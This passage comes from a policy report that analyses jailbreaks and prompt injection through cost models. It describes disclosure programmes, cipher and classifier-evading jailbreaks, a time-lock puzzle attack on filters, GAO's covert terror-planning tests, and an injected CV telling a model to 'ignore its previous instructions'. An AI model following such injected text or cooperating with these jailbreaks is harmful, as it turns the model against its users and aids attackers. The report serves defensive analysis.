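| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, privileged access or special infrastructure | Anyone can look it up and use it |

The Forum adds the scores to get a rating from low to critical, and capability gain limits how much the other factors can change that rating. The Forum still wants developers to use their ordinary policies to deal with jailbreaks that score 0. Kumari reports that the Forum is inviting comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

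A rating is useful only if it changes what the developer does. Anthropic says it will begin deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms a jailbreak in the most severe class, such as one that attackers are using to devastate power grids or banks. It is also setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks and let officials test the fixes.

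Anthropic's discoverability score is 0 for a technique that took months of specialist work or that a trusted researcher keeps confidential. The technique's rating can therefore rise when someone posts it online, even though the weakness hasn't changed, and a developer can hold the rating down by keeping the researcher from publishing.

### Where outsiders can report a jailbreak

Developers can respond to jailbreaks sooner if the people who find them report them. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue that outside researchers have no safe and reliable way to do this. Both have tried to report jailbreaks themselves. Barton-Cooper has found universal jailbreaks in several companies' models, and Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers and governments.

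OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly the only leading developers with a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both pay bounties for jailbreaks that produce help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A researcher must be accepted into the programme and sign a non-disclosure agreement. The company then grades the report by criteria the researcher can't see. Anthropic's terms forbid participants to disclose jailbreaks without its consent, even after it has fixed them.

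Anthropic handles hacking jailbreaks of Fable 5 more openly than weapons jailbreaks. After the suspension, it opened a programme for them on HackerOne, a website where companies receive reports of security flaws. Anyone can submit a jailbreak without signing an agreement, publish it once they have settled the timing with Anthropic, and report it to other affected companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the more open terms to government pressure, because weapons jailbreaks are at least as dangerous yet have the stricter programme. The hacking programme pays nothing, although Anthropic has warned that some researchers may sell their jailbreaks on the black market if there are no well-paid legitimate channels.

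Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI exclude jailbreaks from any programmes they have for reporting security flaws. SpaceXAI directs reports about its models to an email address. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent that address a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automatic reply.

Google says a disclosure programme is the wrong tool for jailbreaks because fixing them takes "long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". It relies on in-product feedback, such as a thumbs-down button, which lets users complain about an answer but gives them nowhere to describe the jailbreak that produced it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that a developer can now block a whole class of jailbreaks after seeing a few examples. Peng and colleagues' results partly support this. Retraining a classifier can be quick, but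 removing the underlying weakness may well take the long effort Google describes.

Barton-Cooper and Gleave suspect that fear of lawsuits also discourages developers from answering reports. Acknowledging a report creates a record that the company knew of the danger, which victims could later use to show negligence. Barton-Cooper and Gleave have no direct evidence for this explanation, and an understaffed safety team would also leave reports unanswered.

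Developers also have a reputational reason for secrecy, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Even FAR.AI, which has contacts at most of the companies, finds that they dispute the severity of the flaws it reports and decide for themselves when to fix them. Independent researchers have less influence and may break a company's terms of use just by testing its model. Moussouris, who built Microsoft's first bounty programme, asks why anyone would sign a non-disclosure agreement just to tell an organisation about its flaws.

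Developers have a case for some secrecy. Publishing a software flaw does users little harm once they have installed the patch, but a fixed jailbreak may work again after small changes, or work unchanged on a rival's model. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore accept that agreements should keep full prompts and harmful answers secret. They would let researchers describe their work in general terms once the jailbreak is fixed or a set period has passed, and tell governments and other affected companies at any time. A general description may still reveal the mechanism, the part that carries over to new prompts. But most of the techniques FAR.AI tested were already public, so one more description would often add little.

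In March 2025 the members of the Frontier Model Forum agreed to share information privately with each other about weaknesses in their models, and the Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing* lists jailbreaks among the examples. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want the companies to publish how much they use this channel. They do not name SpaceXAI, whose Grok models did worst in FAR.AI's test, among the Forum's members.

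In the longer term, they propose an independent clearinghouse modelled on the CERT Coordination Center, which has done similar work for software flaws since 1988. It would accept reports all year, grade them by one published standard, warn every affected developer at once and let the researcher publish after a limited delay. It would also publish how long each company took to fix its models. Gleave has an interest in the proposal because his organisation sells or provides the kind of testing that such a body would need, but experience in software security shows that the arrangement can work.

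In July 2026, researchers from MIT, Stanford and four other universities released FLARE-AI, a free tool that sends reports of AI flaws to the CERT Coordination Center. Developers don't have to respond to the reports they receive.

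## Reusable breaks and per-use costs compared

The sooner a developer learns of a jailbreak, the fewer times attackers can use it. The number of uses matters as much as the cost of finding the jailbreak, but research on jailbreaks rarely reports either. *Compute-Aware Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness in Language Models* (2026) points out that the standard result, a success rate after some number of queries, measures how often an attack works but not what it costs.

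Costs and gains combine into one rule for all the contests. An attack pays when

N × v > F + N × c.

F is the discovery cost, c the per-use cost, v the attacker's gain per use, and N the number of uses before the defender closes the break. A break is profitable if v > F/N + c, and the attacker breaks even after F/(v − c) uses. For example, a break that costs $1,000 to find and $1 to use, and earns $5 each time, breaks even after 250 uses. If c is equal to or greater than v, the attacker never recovers the discovery cost.

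### The contests side by side

In this table, a "use" means one copied film or game, one infected computer, one fraudulent payment, one spam message, one computer attacked through a flaw, or one harmful task completed with a jailbroken model.

| Contest | F (finding a break) | c (each use) | N (uses before it is closed) | v (gain per use) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy protection | Up to months of expert work | Almost nothing | No limit for copies already sold | Price of a film or game | Collapse, sometimes after a profitable delay |
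| Mass-produced malware | Low | Almost nothing | Few, once the first machines report the file | Usually small | Stable advantage for defenders |
| Card fraud | Low for buyers of stolen numbers | Small, higher with one-time codes | A few payments per card | Often tens or hundreds of pounds | Managed loss |
| Bulk spam | Low | Up to $80 per million messages | Millions at first, fewer as filters retrain | About $8 per million in the Storm campaign | Stable advantage for defenders |
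| Software flaws | Hours to months, highest for phones | Often almost nothing | Many, until users install the patch | From nothing to millions of dollars | Endless patch cycle |
| Jailbreaks, weaker safeguards | $58 to $278 | Query fees and accounts | Unknown | From nothing to very large | Close to collapse, except in biology |
| Jailbreaks, strongest safeguards | Over $14,200 by random search, hours for government experts | Query fees and accounts | Unknown | From nothing to very large | Undecided |

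The entries are rough, and some would differ a hundredfold from one attack to the next. But the two stable advantages both came mainly from reducing N. Spammers can still find a new wording easily, and criminals can pack a new malicious file with almost no effort. But mail providers and antivirus companies learn from the first few reports and protect everyone else, so the attacker has to start again before the break has earned much.

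Copy protection companies raised F instead. Denuvo raised it to months of expert work, but its makers couldn't patch copies that pirates already had. N therefore had no limit, and the discovery cost per copy fell to almost nothing, which is the darknet argument in terms of the formula. A high discovery cost worked better where something else limited reuse. On the Xbox One, each user has to tamper with a console's electronics, which keeps c high. Phones install most updates automatically, which keeps N down.

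Banks changed several terms a little by blocking cards after a few suspicious payments and using one-time codes, which make each theft more work and reduce the average loss. The Storm campaign's v was too low to cover the cost of hiring a botnet, while a ransomware gang's v can be so high that the cost of its tools hardly matters.

### What a universal jailbreak costs per use

Suppose an attacker spends $14,200, FAR.AI's lower limit for random search, to find a universal jailbreak for one of the best-defended models. The discovery cost is $1,420 per use if the developer blocks the jailbreak after 10 uses, but $1.42 per use if the attacker shares it and people use it 10,000 times.

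Doubling the discovery cost would add another $1,420 per use in the first case and $1.42 in the second. Making jailbreaks harder to find therefore deters attackers much more when the developer also closes them quickly. A developer that spends only on stronger classifiers, and not on finding the jailbreaks that get past them, is in much the same position as Denuvo because attackers can keep reusing each break.

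The finder pays the full $14,200 and people who copy the prompt pay nothing towards it, so nobody pays the average of $1.42. A finder who wants to make money has to sell the jailbreak or keep it private, and only those sales or private uses help recover the cost. But many finders aren't seeking money, and the hobbyists who posted their prompts online in 2023 covered the discovery cost for everyone else.

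### How bans, identity checks and fixes change the sum

The per-use cost is the one cost that people who copy a jailbreak can't avoid. For a hosted model it is roughly

c = r + A/k,

where r is the cost of the queries and the attacker's time, A is the cost of replacing a banned account, and k is the number of uses before the developer bans it. These figures are invented, with r at $2:

| Safeguards | A | k | c |
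|---|---|---|---|
| Occasional bans | $20 | 20 | $3 |
| Identity checks added | $200 | 20 | $12 |
| Log review added, no identity checks | $20 | 2 | $12 |
| Both added | $200 | 2 | $102 |

Either measure alone makes each use four times as expensive, and the two together make it 34 times as expensive. Bans do little if a new account takes two minutes to open, and making accounts harder to open with an identity check does little if the developer rarely bans anyone. Criminals can evade both measures by using stolen accounts, as they do in card fraud, so A can't exceed the price of one that has already passed the check.

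Bans also raise the cost of finding a jailbreak, because an attacker searching against a live model has to send many prompts that the classifiers block, risking a ban. Timm and colleagues counted only the price of the queries, so their dollar figures leave out the accounts a real attacker might lose.

Fixes reduce N, the number of uses per day multiplied by the number of days the break stays open. At 20 uses a day, a jailbreak reaches 10,000 uses after 500 days, while a fix within half a day limits it to 10. Sharing a jailbreak increases its daily use but tends to shorten its lifetime. Someone who keeps it private and uses it once a day for 300 days would pay about $47 per use for discovery, compared with $1.42 for a widely shared prompt and $1,420 for one fixed after 10 uses.

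### How long shared jailbreaks last

Few figures exist for how long a jailbreak lasts, and most are old. Shen and colleagues' oldest effective prompt lasted about eight months and the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions" about 22, but both figures date from a time when developers relied mainly on refusal training. Both examples also outlasted other prompts, so they are weak evidence of how long a typical one works.

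In *JailbreaksOverTime*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied how quickly the jailbreaks in circulation change. They assembled 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless requests from February to December 2023. Some of the jailbreaks came from JailbreakChat, a website where users voted for prompts that worked, and the researchers used the votes to estimate how popular each prompt was on a given day.

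A detector trained on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. It still caught more than 94%, which suggests that most people were sharing variations on familiar prompts. Piet and colleagues then retrained a detector every week on its own labels for new prompts. At a setting that blocked one harmless request in 1,000, weekly retraining reduced the share of missed jailbreaks from 4% to 0.3% without new human labels.

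This experiment measured whether a detector recognised the prompts, not how long the prompts kept working on ChatGPT. It also assumed that attackers didn't know about the detector, so it describes people who copy prompts better than it describes attackers who adapt. The result is encouraging for defending against copiers, since a provider that retrains every week could keep N small at little expense.

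A detector that learns from its own labels can miss a new kind of attack. Piet and colleagues therefore built a second system, which separates a suspicious prompt into the jailbreak and the harmful question. It attaches the jailbreak to other harmful questions and checks whether a model answers them. If the model does, the jailbreak is probably reusable, even if it resembles nothing seen before. The system missed 4.1% of successful jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 1% of harmless requests. That false positive rate is too high for automatic blocking, but the system could help a developer find jailbreaks that nobody has reported.

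### The jailbreak tax

A jailbreak can work and still produce poor answers, which lowers the attacker's gain per use. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, defined the loss as

tax = (B − J)/B,

where B is the model's accuracy before anyone teaches it to refuse, and J is its accuracy on the questions it answers after a jailbreak. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, the tax is 25%.

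Judging whether bomb instructions are correct takes an expert, so Nikolić and colleagues used mathematics and biology questions with known answers. They trained or instructed Meta's Llama models to refuse these subjects, then attacked them with eight kinds of jailbreak. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, they relied on its existing refusals and rewrote school arithmetic problems to be about bombs or drug trafficking. They kept only the problems the model could solve when the same arithmetic was about unicorns and magic potions, to rule out errors caused by the odd wording.

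The tax, meaning the accuracy a model loses when it is jailbroken, varied widely between attacks. Filling the prompt with examples of a model answering forbidden questions reduced accuracy very little. An attack in which another language model keeps rewriting the request reduced accuracy on mathematics by up to 92%. The largest loss on Claude 3.5 Haiku was 26%. Jailbreaks that succeeded equally often could reduce accuracy by very different amounts, and the largest Llama model did not generally lose less than the smaller ones.

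Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic reached a different conclusion about stronger models in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*. They tested 28 jailbreaks on five Claude models, using multiple-choice questions, mostly about biology. Most of the jailbreaks came from bounty participants and government testers who had attacked real safeguards. For each jailbreak, the researchers tried ten ways of asking the question and kept the best result, as a competent attacker would. Claude Haiku 4.5, the weakest model, lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6, the strongest, lost 7.7% when it could reason at length.

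The kind of jailbreak may explain much of the difference between the two studies. Nineteen of the 28 jailbreaks hid the question in a cipher, and weaker models often failed because they couldn't decode it. Opus 4.5 could read several ciphers that Haiku 4.5 could not, so this part of the tax shrinks as models improve.

The best attack carried almost no jailbreak tax. Boundary Point Jailbreaking, an automated method Davies and colleagues published in February 2026, searches for a piece of text that misleads the classifier when placed in front of a question. The question itself stays readable, and Opus 4.6 lost only 2% of its accuracy under the attack. In a test with 25 harmful biology requests, the attack got past Anthropic's classifier 92% to 100% of the time, depending on the model. A single search produced 135 of these texts, so blocking one would not have fixed the break. Zhu and colleagues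 advise developers not to count on a jailbreak tax when arguing that a model is safe. Their advice is more credible because it comes from Anthropic, whose classifiers the attack defeated.

Even a small loss of accuracy from a jailbreak may matter in long tasks. A model that normally gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes all ten in about 60% of attempts. A 7.7% loss at each step reduces that to about 27%, and a 2% loss to about 49%, assuming that the steps are independent and the attacker can't correct mistakes. Zhu and colleagues found an average loss of 40% in a preliminary test on a multi-step task. But the jailbreak that OpenAI tested on GPT-5.6 Sol hardly affected its score on hacking tasks, where an attacker can also check the code by running it. The loss is therefore mainly a problem for attackers with crude jailbreaks and tasks they can't check.

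### Whether more spending favours the defender

Developers are spending more on safeguards, and attackers can automate their search for jailbreaks. In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) examined what happens when both sides of a contest increase their efforts together. They concluded that, for software flaws, the increase helps attackers at first and defenders later.

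In their model a program has V flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, a defender independently finds and fixes D, and no new flaws appear. The attacker is then left with an average of

A × (1 − D/V)

usable flaws. Take a program with 100 flaws. If each side finds 10, the attacker has 9 that the defender missed. If each finds 50, the attacker has 25. If each finds 90, the attacker is back to 9, and if each finds all 100, nothing is left. At low effort the two sides mostly find different flaws, while at high effort the defender has found nearly everything the attacker could use.

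Garfinkel and Dafoe list conditions that together produce this pattern. Fully covering a weak point must stop attacks there, and a defender with enough money must be able to cover every weak point. At lower spending, some gaps must remain, and one gap must be enough for the attack to succeed. They think missile defence probably fails the condition that every weak point can be covered. If a ship fires two interceptors at each missile and each interceptor hits half the time, a quarter of the missiles get through. Doubling both the missiles and the interceptors doubles the number that get through, and this can continue because a ship can't surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors.

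Defenses against jailbreaks clearly leave gaps, and an attacker needs only one universal jailbreak. It is less certain whether a developer can fully close a gap. Peng and colleagues' retrained classifier handled familiar attacks better than altered ones. Closing every gap is harder still. FAR.AI's 67 techniques alone can be combined in more than 100 million ways, and if Vassilev's proof is correct, there will always be some prompt that works.

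However, a developer doesn't have to block jailbreak prompts one by one. If most of them rely on a limited number of mechanisms, and fixing a mechanism also blocks its variations, defending a model is like searching for software flaws. If each rewording has its own small chance of getting through, it is more like missile defence, and more attempts bring more successes. Even then, the developer has an advantage over missile defence, because it can stop the person sending the attempts by banning their account.

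Defenses appear to be at different stages against different attackers. FAR.AI's fixed combinations failed against the two strongest models, which suggests that those models' developers have covered most of what an attacker can assemble from public techniques. The UK AI Security Institute's successes against GPT-5.6 Sol show that skilled, adaptive attackers can still find gaps. Automation could help developers, because they can run the same automated attacks as their opponents before releasing a model, and Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better when both sides tend to find the same flaws.

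More spending by both sides will therefore probably favour developers in the long run, provided they carry their fixes over to each new model. But a new model that can read a code its predecessor could not, or work in a new kind of file, adds weak points that the developer has to find. Garfinkel and Dafoe's calculation leaves these out, and they say defenders gain decisively only if they find flaws faster than new ones appear.

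### Moving to the weakest model

An attacker who can choose between models will pay only for the cheapest one that can do the job. Timm and colleagues warn that terrorists whom one model refuses could "shop around" for another. In their tests, if SpaceXAI matched the best safeguards, the lowest price would rise only from Grok's $58 to Gemini's $278. It would pass $14,200 only if Google improved its safeguards as well.

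The subtitle of *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* therefore describes frontier AI as only as safe as its weakest model, which is too strong because a poorly defended model may not be able to do what the attacker wants. A better-defended model's safeguards still protect whatever it can do that the others can't, until a poorly defended model catches up. Biology is also an exception for now, since even the less well-defended models resisted random search there.

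Timm and colleagues themselves switched to open-weight models to rate how harmful their test requests were, because commercial models often refused. For downloaded copies of such a model, N has no limit and c is little more than the cost of running them.

Card thieves also moved to easier targets when chips made cards harder to counterfeit, but banks could protect their own customers. A developer with strong safeguards can't protect the victims of someone who uses a rival's model. Timm and colleagues therefore propose a minimum standard for every leading model, under which no known or easily discovered combination of common jailbreaks should reliably produce usable help with hacking or mass-casualty weapons. They stress that a model can meet this standard and still be insecure.

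### Attackers who don't need a profit

The formula works best for spammers and card thieves, who stop when an attack loses money. But Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite reports that the terrorist group Boko Haram trains its members to jailbreak language models for help with solving weapons problems, designing explosives and planning attacks. Some former members said they would be willing to use chemical or biological weapons.

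For such a group v has no market price. The relevant question is whether it can afford the attack at all:

F + N × c ≤ B,

where B is its budget. A group that needs a jailbreak for one project may be content with N = 1, and $14,200 is not much for an organisation that buys weapons. Closing the jailbreak after ten uses would ruin a criminal's business but might come nine uses too late here. High costs can still stop a lone attacker with little money, and a jailbreak that takes rare skill can stop a group that has money but no experts.

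The formula also leaves out the victims' losses, which can be many times what the attacker earns, as they were with spam. A barely profitable attack can therefore do far more damage than a very profitable one. A developer that uses the formula to decide which jailbreaks to fix first could get the order wrong unless it also estimates the harm from each use.

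## Where the comparison fails for language models

A failure rate that mail providers and banks can tolerate may be far too high when a failure means helping someone with weapons, and repeated attempts make the problem worse.

### A 99.9% filter and a weapon

Suppose a model's safeguards stop 99.9% of attempts to get help with a weapon, and attackers make 1,000 attempts. If every attempt has the same chance and none affects another, all 1,000 fail with a probability of 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance that at least one succeeds is

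1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

To reduce this to 1%, the safeguards would have to stop about 99.999% of attempts. The shop in the card-fraud example could accept payments with up to a 2.9% chance of fraud, but only because a fraudulent payment cost it $100.

Real attempts are not independent. Suppose the 1,000 attempts are 50 ideas, each tried in 20 wordings, and an idea works in all its wordings or in none. If one idea in 1,000 works, the chance of at least one success falls from 63% to about 5%. But an attacker with a working idea now succeeds 20 times, so the average number of successes is still one. Breaches are rarer, but each one yields more answers. This helps a developer who fears the damage from a single answer, but helps less against projects that need dozens of answers, because one working idea may supply them all.

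Failures do cluster in this way, since *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* reports hundreds of reliable jailbreaks for two models and none for two others. Chance also matters, because a model's output is partly random. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reports that the open-weight model DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused hacking tasks, and that testers got past these refusals by repeating the task a few times.

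The calculation also doesn't account for an attacker learning from each refusal. *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Cisco researchers got information about biological weapons from major chatbots within five turns, with success rates as high as 88%. The 63% is therefore an illustration, and the true figure could be higher or lower.

One forbidden answer is still far from a completed attack. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, covertly tested ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok in spring 2026. Its investigators asked two chatbots for help with a car bomb and the other two for help with an attack on the electrical grid. GAO's *Covert Testing Used Common Platforms to Create Viable Attack Plans* (2026) reports that all four chatbots' safeguards reacted, for example with refusals. The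 investigators got around these safeguards with common techniques and had usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours.

GAO considered the resulting plans largely viable, but IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* reports that one proposed date matched no scheduled event, and that other answers contained inaccurate maps or overlooked physical barriers. The investigators also used outside sources and their own experience to assemble the plans, according to MeriTalk's *GAO Finds 4 AI Platforms Helped Plan Attacks During Testing*. GAO accepts that whether a real attack succeeded would depend on circumstances beyond what the chatbots supplied.

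None of the information was new. GAO says the chatbots' contribution was to turn it into plans within hours instead of weeks or months, but it did not measure the time saved. FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* reports that Anthropic objected to the lack of a comparison with people working without a model. GAO agreed that such a comparison would be useful but said that measuring a speed advantage was outside its scope. Zhu and colleagues found that their jailbroken Claude models lost considerably more accuracy on reasoning tasks than on recalling facts, so an attacker may find it easier to get correct facts than a correct plan.

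Someone who gets an answer from a jailbroken model must still carry out the attack, which lowers the risk but does not remove it. If one successful jailbreak in 100 led to an attack, the 1,000 attempts would have about a 1% chance of producing at least one attack. Whether that is acceptable depends on how many people the attack could kill, and 1,000 attempts is a small number for a service with hundreds of millions of users. Low tolerance for harm favours attackers and makes spam and card fraud poor guides to preventing mass-casualty weapons. They are better guides to preventing minor misuse, such as help with writing scam emails.

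### No victim to report a success

Banks learn from chargebacks which payments were fraudulent, and mail providers learn from complaints which messages were spam. After a successful jailbreak, the user has no reason to report it, and nobody else has seen the exchange. If someone later uses the answer to harm another person, the victim may never learn that a language model was involved.

GAO's investigators worked without the developers' knowledge, so their test also gave some idea of what developers notice. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing ended, according to IBTimes UK. Two other companies removed parts of the chat histories, and GAO could not tell whether this was a safety measure or an error.

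The provider of a hosted model can keep the text of every exchange, while a bank sees little more than the amount, shop and device for each payment. But the provider has no label showing which exchanges were successful jailbreaks. Suppose a million requests include 100 malicious ones and the classifier misses one of these. A reviewer who read 10,000 of the passed exchanges at random would have about a 1% chance of finding it. Payment companies can get labels by approving a few suspicious payments and seeing which ones customers dispute. A model developer can't do the same by giving out weapons instructions and seeing who misuses them.

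A developer can learn a lot from a success once an outsider reports it. OpenAI replayed the requests behind 325 of ChatGPT's responses to GAO on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI says the new model generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives. FedScoop reports that OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies. If those were the only three, more than 99% of the responses were acceptable by OpenAI's standard, yet GAO maintained that ChatGPT had provided information someone could use in an attack. A conversation can therefore provide such information and still score well on the share of acceptable responses.

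Mail providers could protect everyone after the first few complaints, but defenders of language models lack that feedback, which favours attackers. Spam is therefore again a poor guide, and so is card fraud. Click fraud is closer, because advertisers can't recognise most bad clicks either. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say that Russian cybercriminals have already used jailbreaks in hacking, but we can't tell from the known cases how many others went unnoticed.

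### Requests that are harmful only in the wrong hands

A recipient can usually tell whether a message is spam, and a cardholder knows whether a payment was genuine. No one is similarly placed to judge a dual-use request to a language model, such as a request for an exploit. The prompt contains only what the user chooses to say about who they are and whose permission they have.

Anthropic therefore decides which requests to block partly by whether attackers or defenders would gain more. It blocks requests for ways to evade antivirus software because these help attackers far more than defenders, although defenders use them regularly. It intends to let analysts take malware apart to see how it works, but not to let anyone debug it. An analyst trying to get a broken sample to run may need help with both taking it apart and debugging it.

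GAO's Kevin Walsh told an interviewer that identifying the motive behind a question is "currently beyond this technology". A human who saw only the prompt often couldn't identify it either. OpenAI's published rules require its models to refuse if the context indicates illicit intent, even if the same information would be appropriate in another context. This catches criminals who reveal their purpose, but it also gives other criminals a reason to invent an innocent one.

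Developers can consider the account as well as the text. SpaceXAI told GAO that it applies different moderation policies to different accounts, and that the paid American accounts GAO used carry less risk than free or foreign ones. That may be true on average, but GAO's investigators obtained information for an attack through such an account, and criminals can buy or steal one.

Because attackers and professionals can send a language model the same request, attackers who pass as professionals can get help, while some honest professionals are refused. Spam filtering is a weak guide to this problem because it could rely on recipients' judgement. Endpoint security is a better guide because an administrator and an intruder may run the same PowerShell command. Checking who the user is, as banks do, may be a partial remedy, and Anthropic takes this approach when it limits Mythos 5 to trusted partners.

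### Text that is both data and instructions

Software makers have sometimes removed a whole class of flaws. Prepared statements, for example, prevent SQL injection wherever programmers use them. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), technical director David C argues that some security engineers are wrong to expect a similar cure for prompt injection.

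David C gives the example of a recruiter who has a model score job applications. An applicant hides a line in a CV that tells the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the candidate. A database can keep commands and data apart, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text before it. Developers can mark the CV as data, or train the model to give it less weight than the recruiter's instructions, but both methods impose a distinction that the underlying system does not make. He thinks there's a good chance that nobody will ever fully prevent this kind of attack, known as prompt injection.

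He prefers to compare the model to a "confused deputy", a program that an attacker tricks into using privileges the attacker lacks. Programmers can repair an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers a language model "inherently confusable". He advises limiting what the model can do. For example, a model that reads emails from strangers should not have access to tools that those strangers could not use themselves. If the remaining risk is unacceptable for a system, he says, a language model may be the wrong choice for it.

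Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) compared prompt injection with online scams and said that neither is likely ever to be fully "solved". Atlas is a browser with an agent, a model that can click, type and send messages for the user. In OpenAI's demonstration, the user asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, but the agent read a planted email and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead. The comparison is not very reassuring, since British losses from scams that trick bank customers rose in 2025 and again in early 2026.

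In a prompt injection, an outsider turns the model against its user, whereas in a jailbreak the user is the attacker and the safeguards protect other people. A perfect boundary between data and instructions would defeat an instruction hidden in a CV, but it would not stop a user who asks for a weapon recipe as part of a story, because the user is entitled to give instructions. Taking away the model's tools also helps less against jailbreaks, since the answer itself may be dangerous. Developers can expect better feedback about prompt injection, because a user will complain if an agent sends a resignation letter on their behalf without permission.

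Some of the NCSC's advice on prompt injection also applies to jailbreaks. David C warns against lists of forbidden phrases, because an attacker can reword an attack in endless ways. He also expects attackers to need several tries to refine an attack, so logs of failed attempts can give an early warning. The lack of a boundary between instructions and data favours attackers and makes the fix for SQL injection a poor model for either problem, though developers can still patch attacks one at a time.

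### Filters weaker than the model

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some models cannot be protected by any prompt filter that runs much faster than the model itself. The result formalizes a weakness that co-author Shafi Goldwasser saw in small filters. Their proof hides a harmful request in a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to create but slow to solve.

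In a toy version of the puzzle, the solver starts with 2 and squares it ten times, keeping only the remainder after division by 77 each time. The results are 4, 16, 25, 9, 4, 16, 25, 9, 4 and 16, so the answer is 16. Ten squarings raise 2 to the power of 1,024. Someone who knows that 77 is 7 × 11 can replace 1,024 with its remainder after division by 6 × 10 = 60, which is 4, and get 2⁴ = 16 at once. With prime numbers hundreds of digits long, only the person who set the puzzle can use this shortcut, and everyone else has to do the squarings one after another.

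The attack then takes four steps:

1. The attacker locks a harmful request in a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter does not.
2. The locked puzzle looks like random numbers. A small program that writes innocent prompts needs random numbers to choose its words, so the attacker gives it the puzzle to use instead.
3. The filter receives a prompt that looks innocent, such as a request for a poem, and can't tell it from a prompt written with truly random numbers.
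4. The model works back from the words to the puzzle, solves it and carries out the hidden request.

The last step needs a model built to behave this way, and Ball and colleagues acknowledge that theirs may seem contrived. They prove that such models exist, but not that ChatGPT is one of them. Cohen's proof similarly relied on a virus written to contradict its detector. Their proof also assumes that time-lock puzzles are as secure as cryptographers believe. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* goes beyond the theorem when it suggests that any protection can be bypassed.

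But a much simpler puzzle has worked on real products. Quanta Magazine describes an experiment in which Jaiden Fairoze and colleagues replaced each letter of a request with another, so that "bomb" might become "cpnc", and told the model how to decode it. The filters on Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok let the prompts through, and the models decoded and answered them.

The theorem about prompts covers only filters that can't see inside the model, so it doesn't apply to Anthropic's probes, which read the model's activations. Filtering the model's answers may also help. Ball and colleagues have a separate theorem about output filters, but it concerns answers whose harm is hard to recognise, such as a business plan that subtly excludes certain clients. They point out that output filters are easy to build when harm is easy to recognise.

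The comparison to spam also needs care because a jailbreak only has to make sense to the model. A spam message has to make sense to an ordinary reader, which limits how far the spammer can disguise it. This difference favours attackers when the developer relies on a cheap filter that is less capable than the model, since the model may understand a disguised request that the filter misses.

### A product that stays on the developer's machines

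Copy protection is an overly pessimistic guide to defending hosted models, because their providers, unlike film studios, can change or withdraw the product at any time. It is a good guide to defending open-weight models, which people can download and even retrain to stop refusing harmful requests.

How long hosted safeguards can restrict access to a dangerous ability depends on how soon an open-weight model has the same ability. AISI measured this delay for hacking in 2026. It gave models 70 separate tasks, with five attempts at each, and had them attack simulated company networks. Taking over one network required 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours.

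| Open-weight model | Similar result on separate tasks | Result on the 32-step network | Cost of one network run |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6, released 4 months earlier | Level with Claude Opus 4.5, released almost 7 months earlier | About $46 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Claude Opus 4.5, released 5 months earlier | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5, released 7 months earlier | About $1.19 |

The same network run cost about $85 with either Opus model. AISI concluded that the best open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best hosted ones, compared with 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The network results are weaker evidence than the task results, because AISI had fewer networks than tasks. The networks also had no active defenders, so any of these models would do worse against a well-protected company than in the tests.

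On these figures, safeguards on a hosted model delay wide access to a given level of hacking ability by about half a year. Denuvo also delayed piracy, which gave game publishers time to sell copies, but software makers can use this delay, which AISI calls preparation time, to find and fix flaws.

The lag could easily change. In April 2026, AISI saw some of its largest jumps in models' hacking ability, with Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. If open-weight models stayed 4 to 7 months behind, they would match those two between August and November, but AISI says its results can't predict whether they will. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) later tested Kimi K3, another open-weight model. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind the leading American models, and that its safeguards blocked neither exploit development nor offensive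 hacking. AISI also warns against applying its estimate to other subjects, so the lag for biology may be quite different.

### Models that search for jailbreaks

The developer of a hosted model can test attacks on it in private, whereas with antivirus programs the attacker has that advantage. Automation makes this advantage more useful, but it also makes attacks easier.

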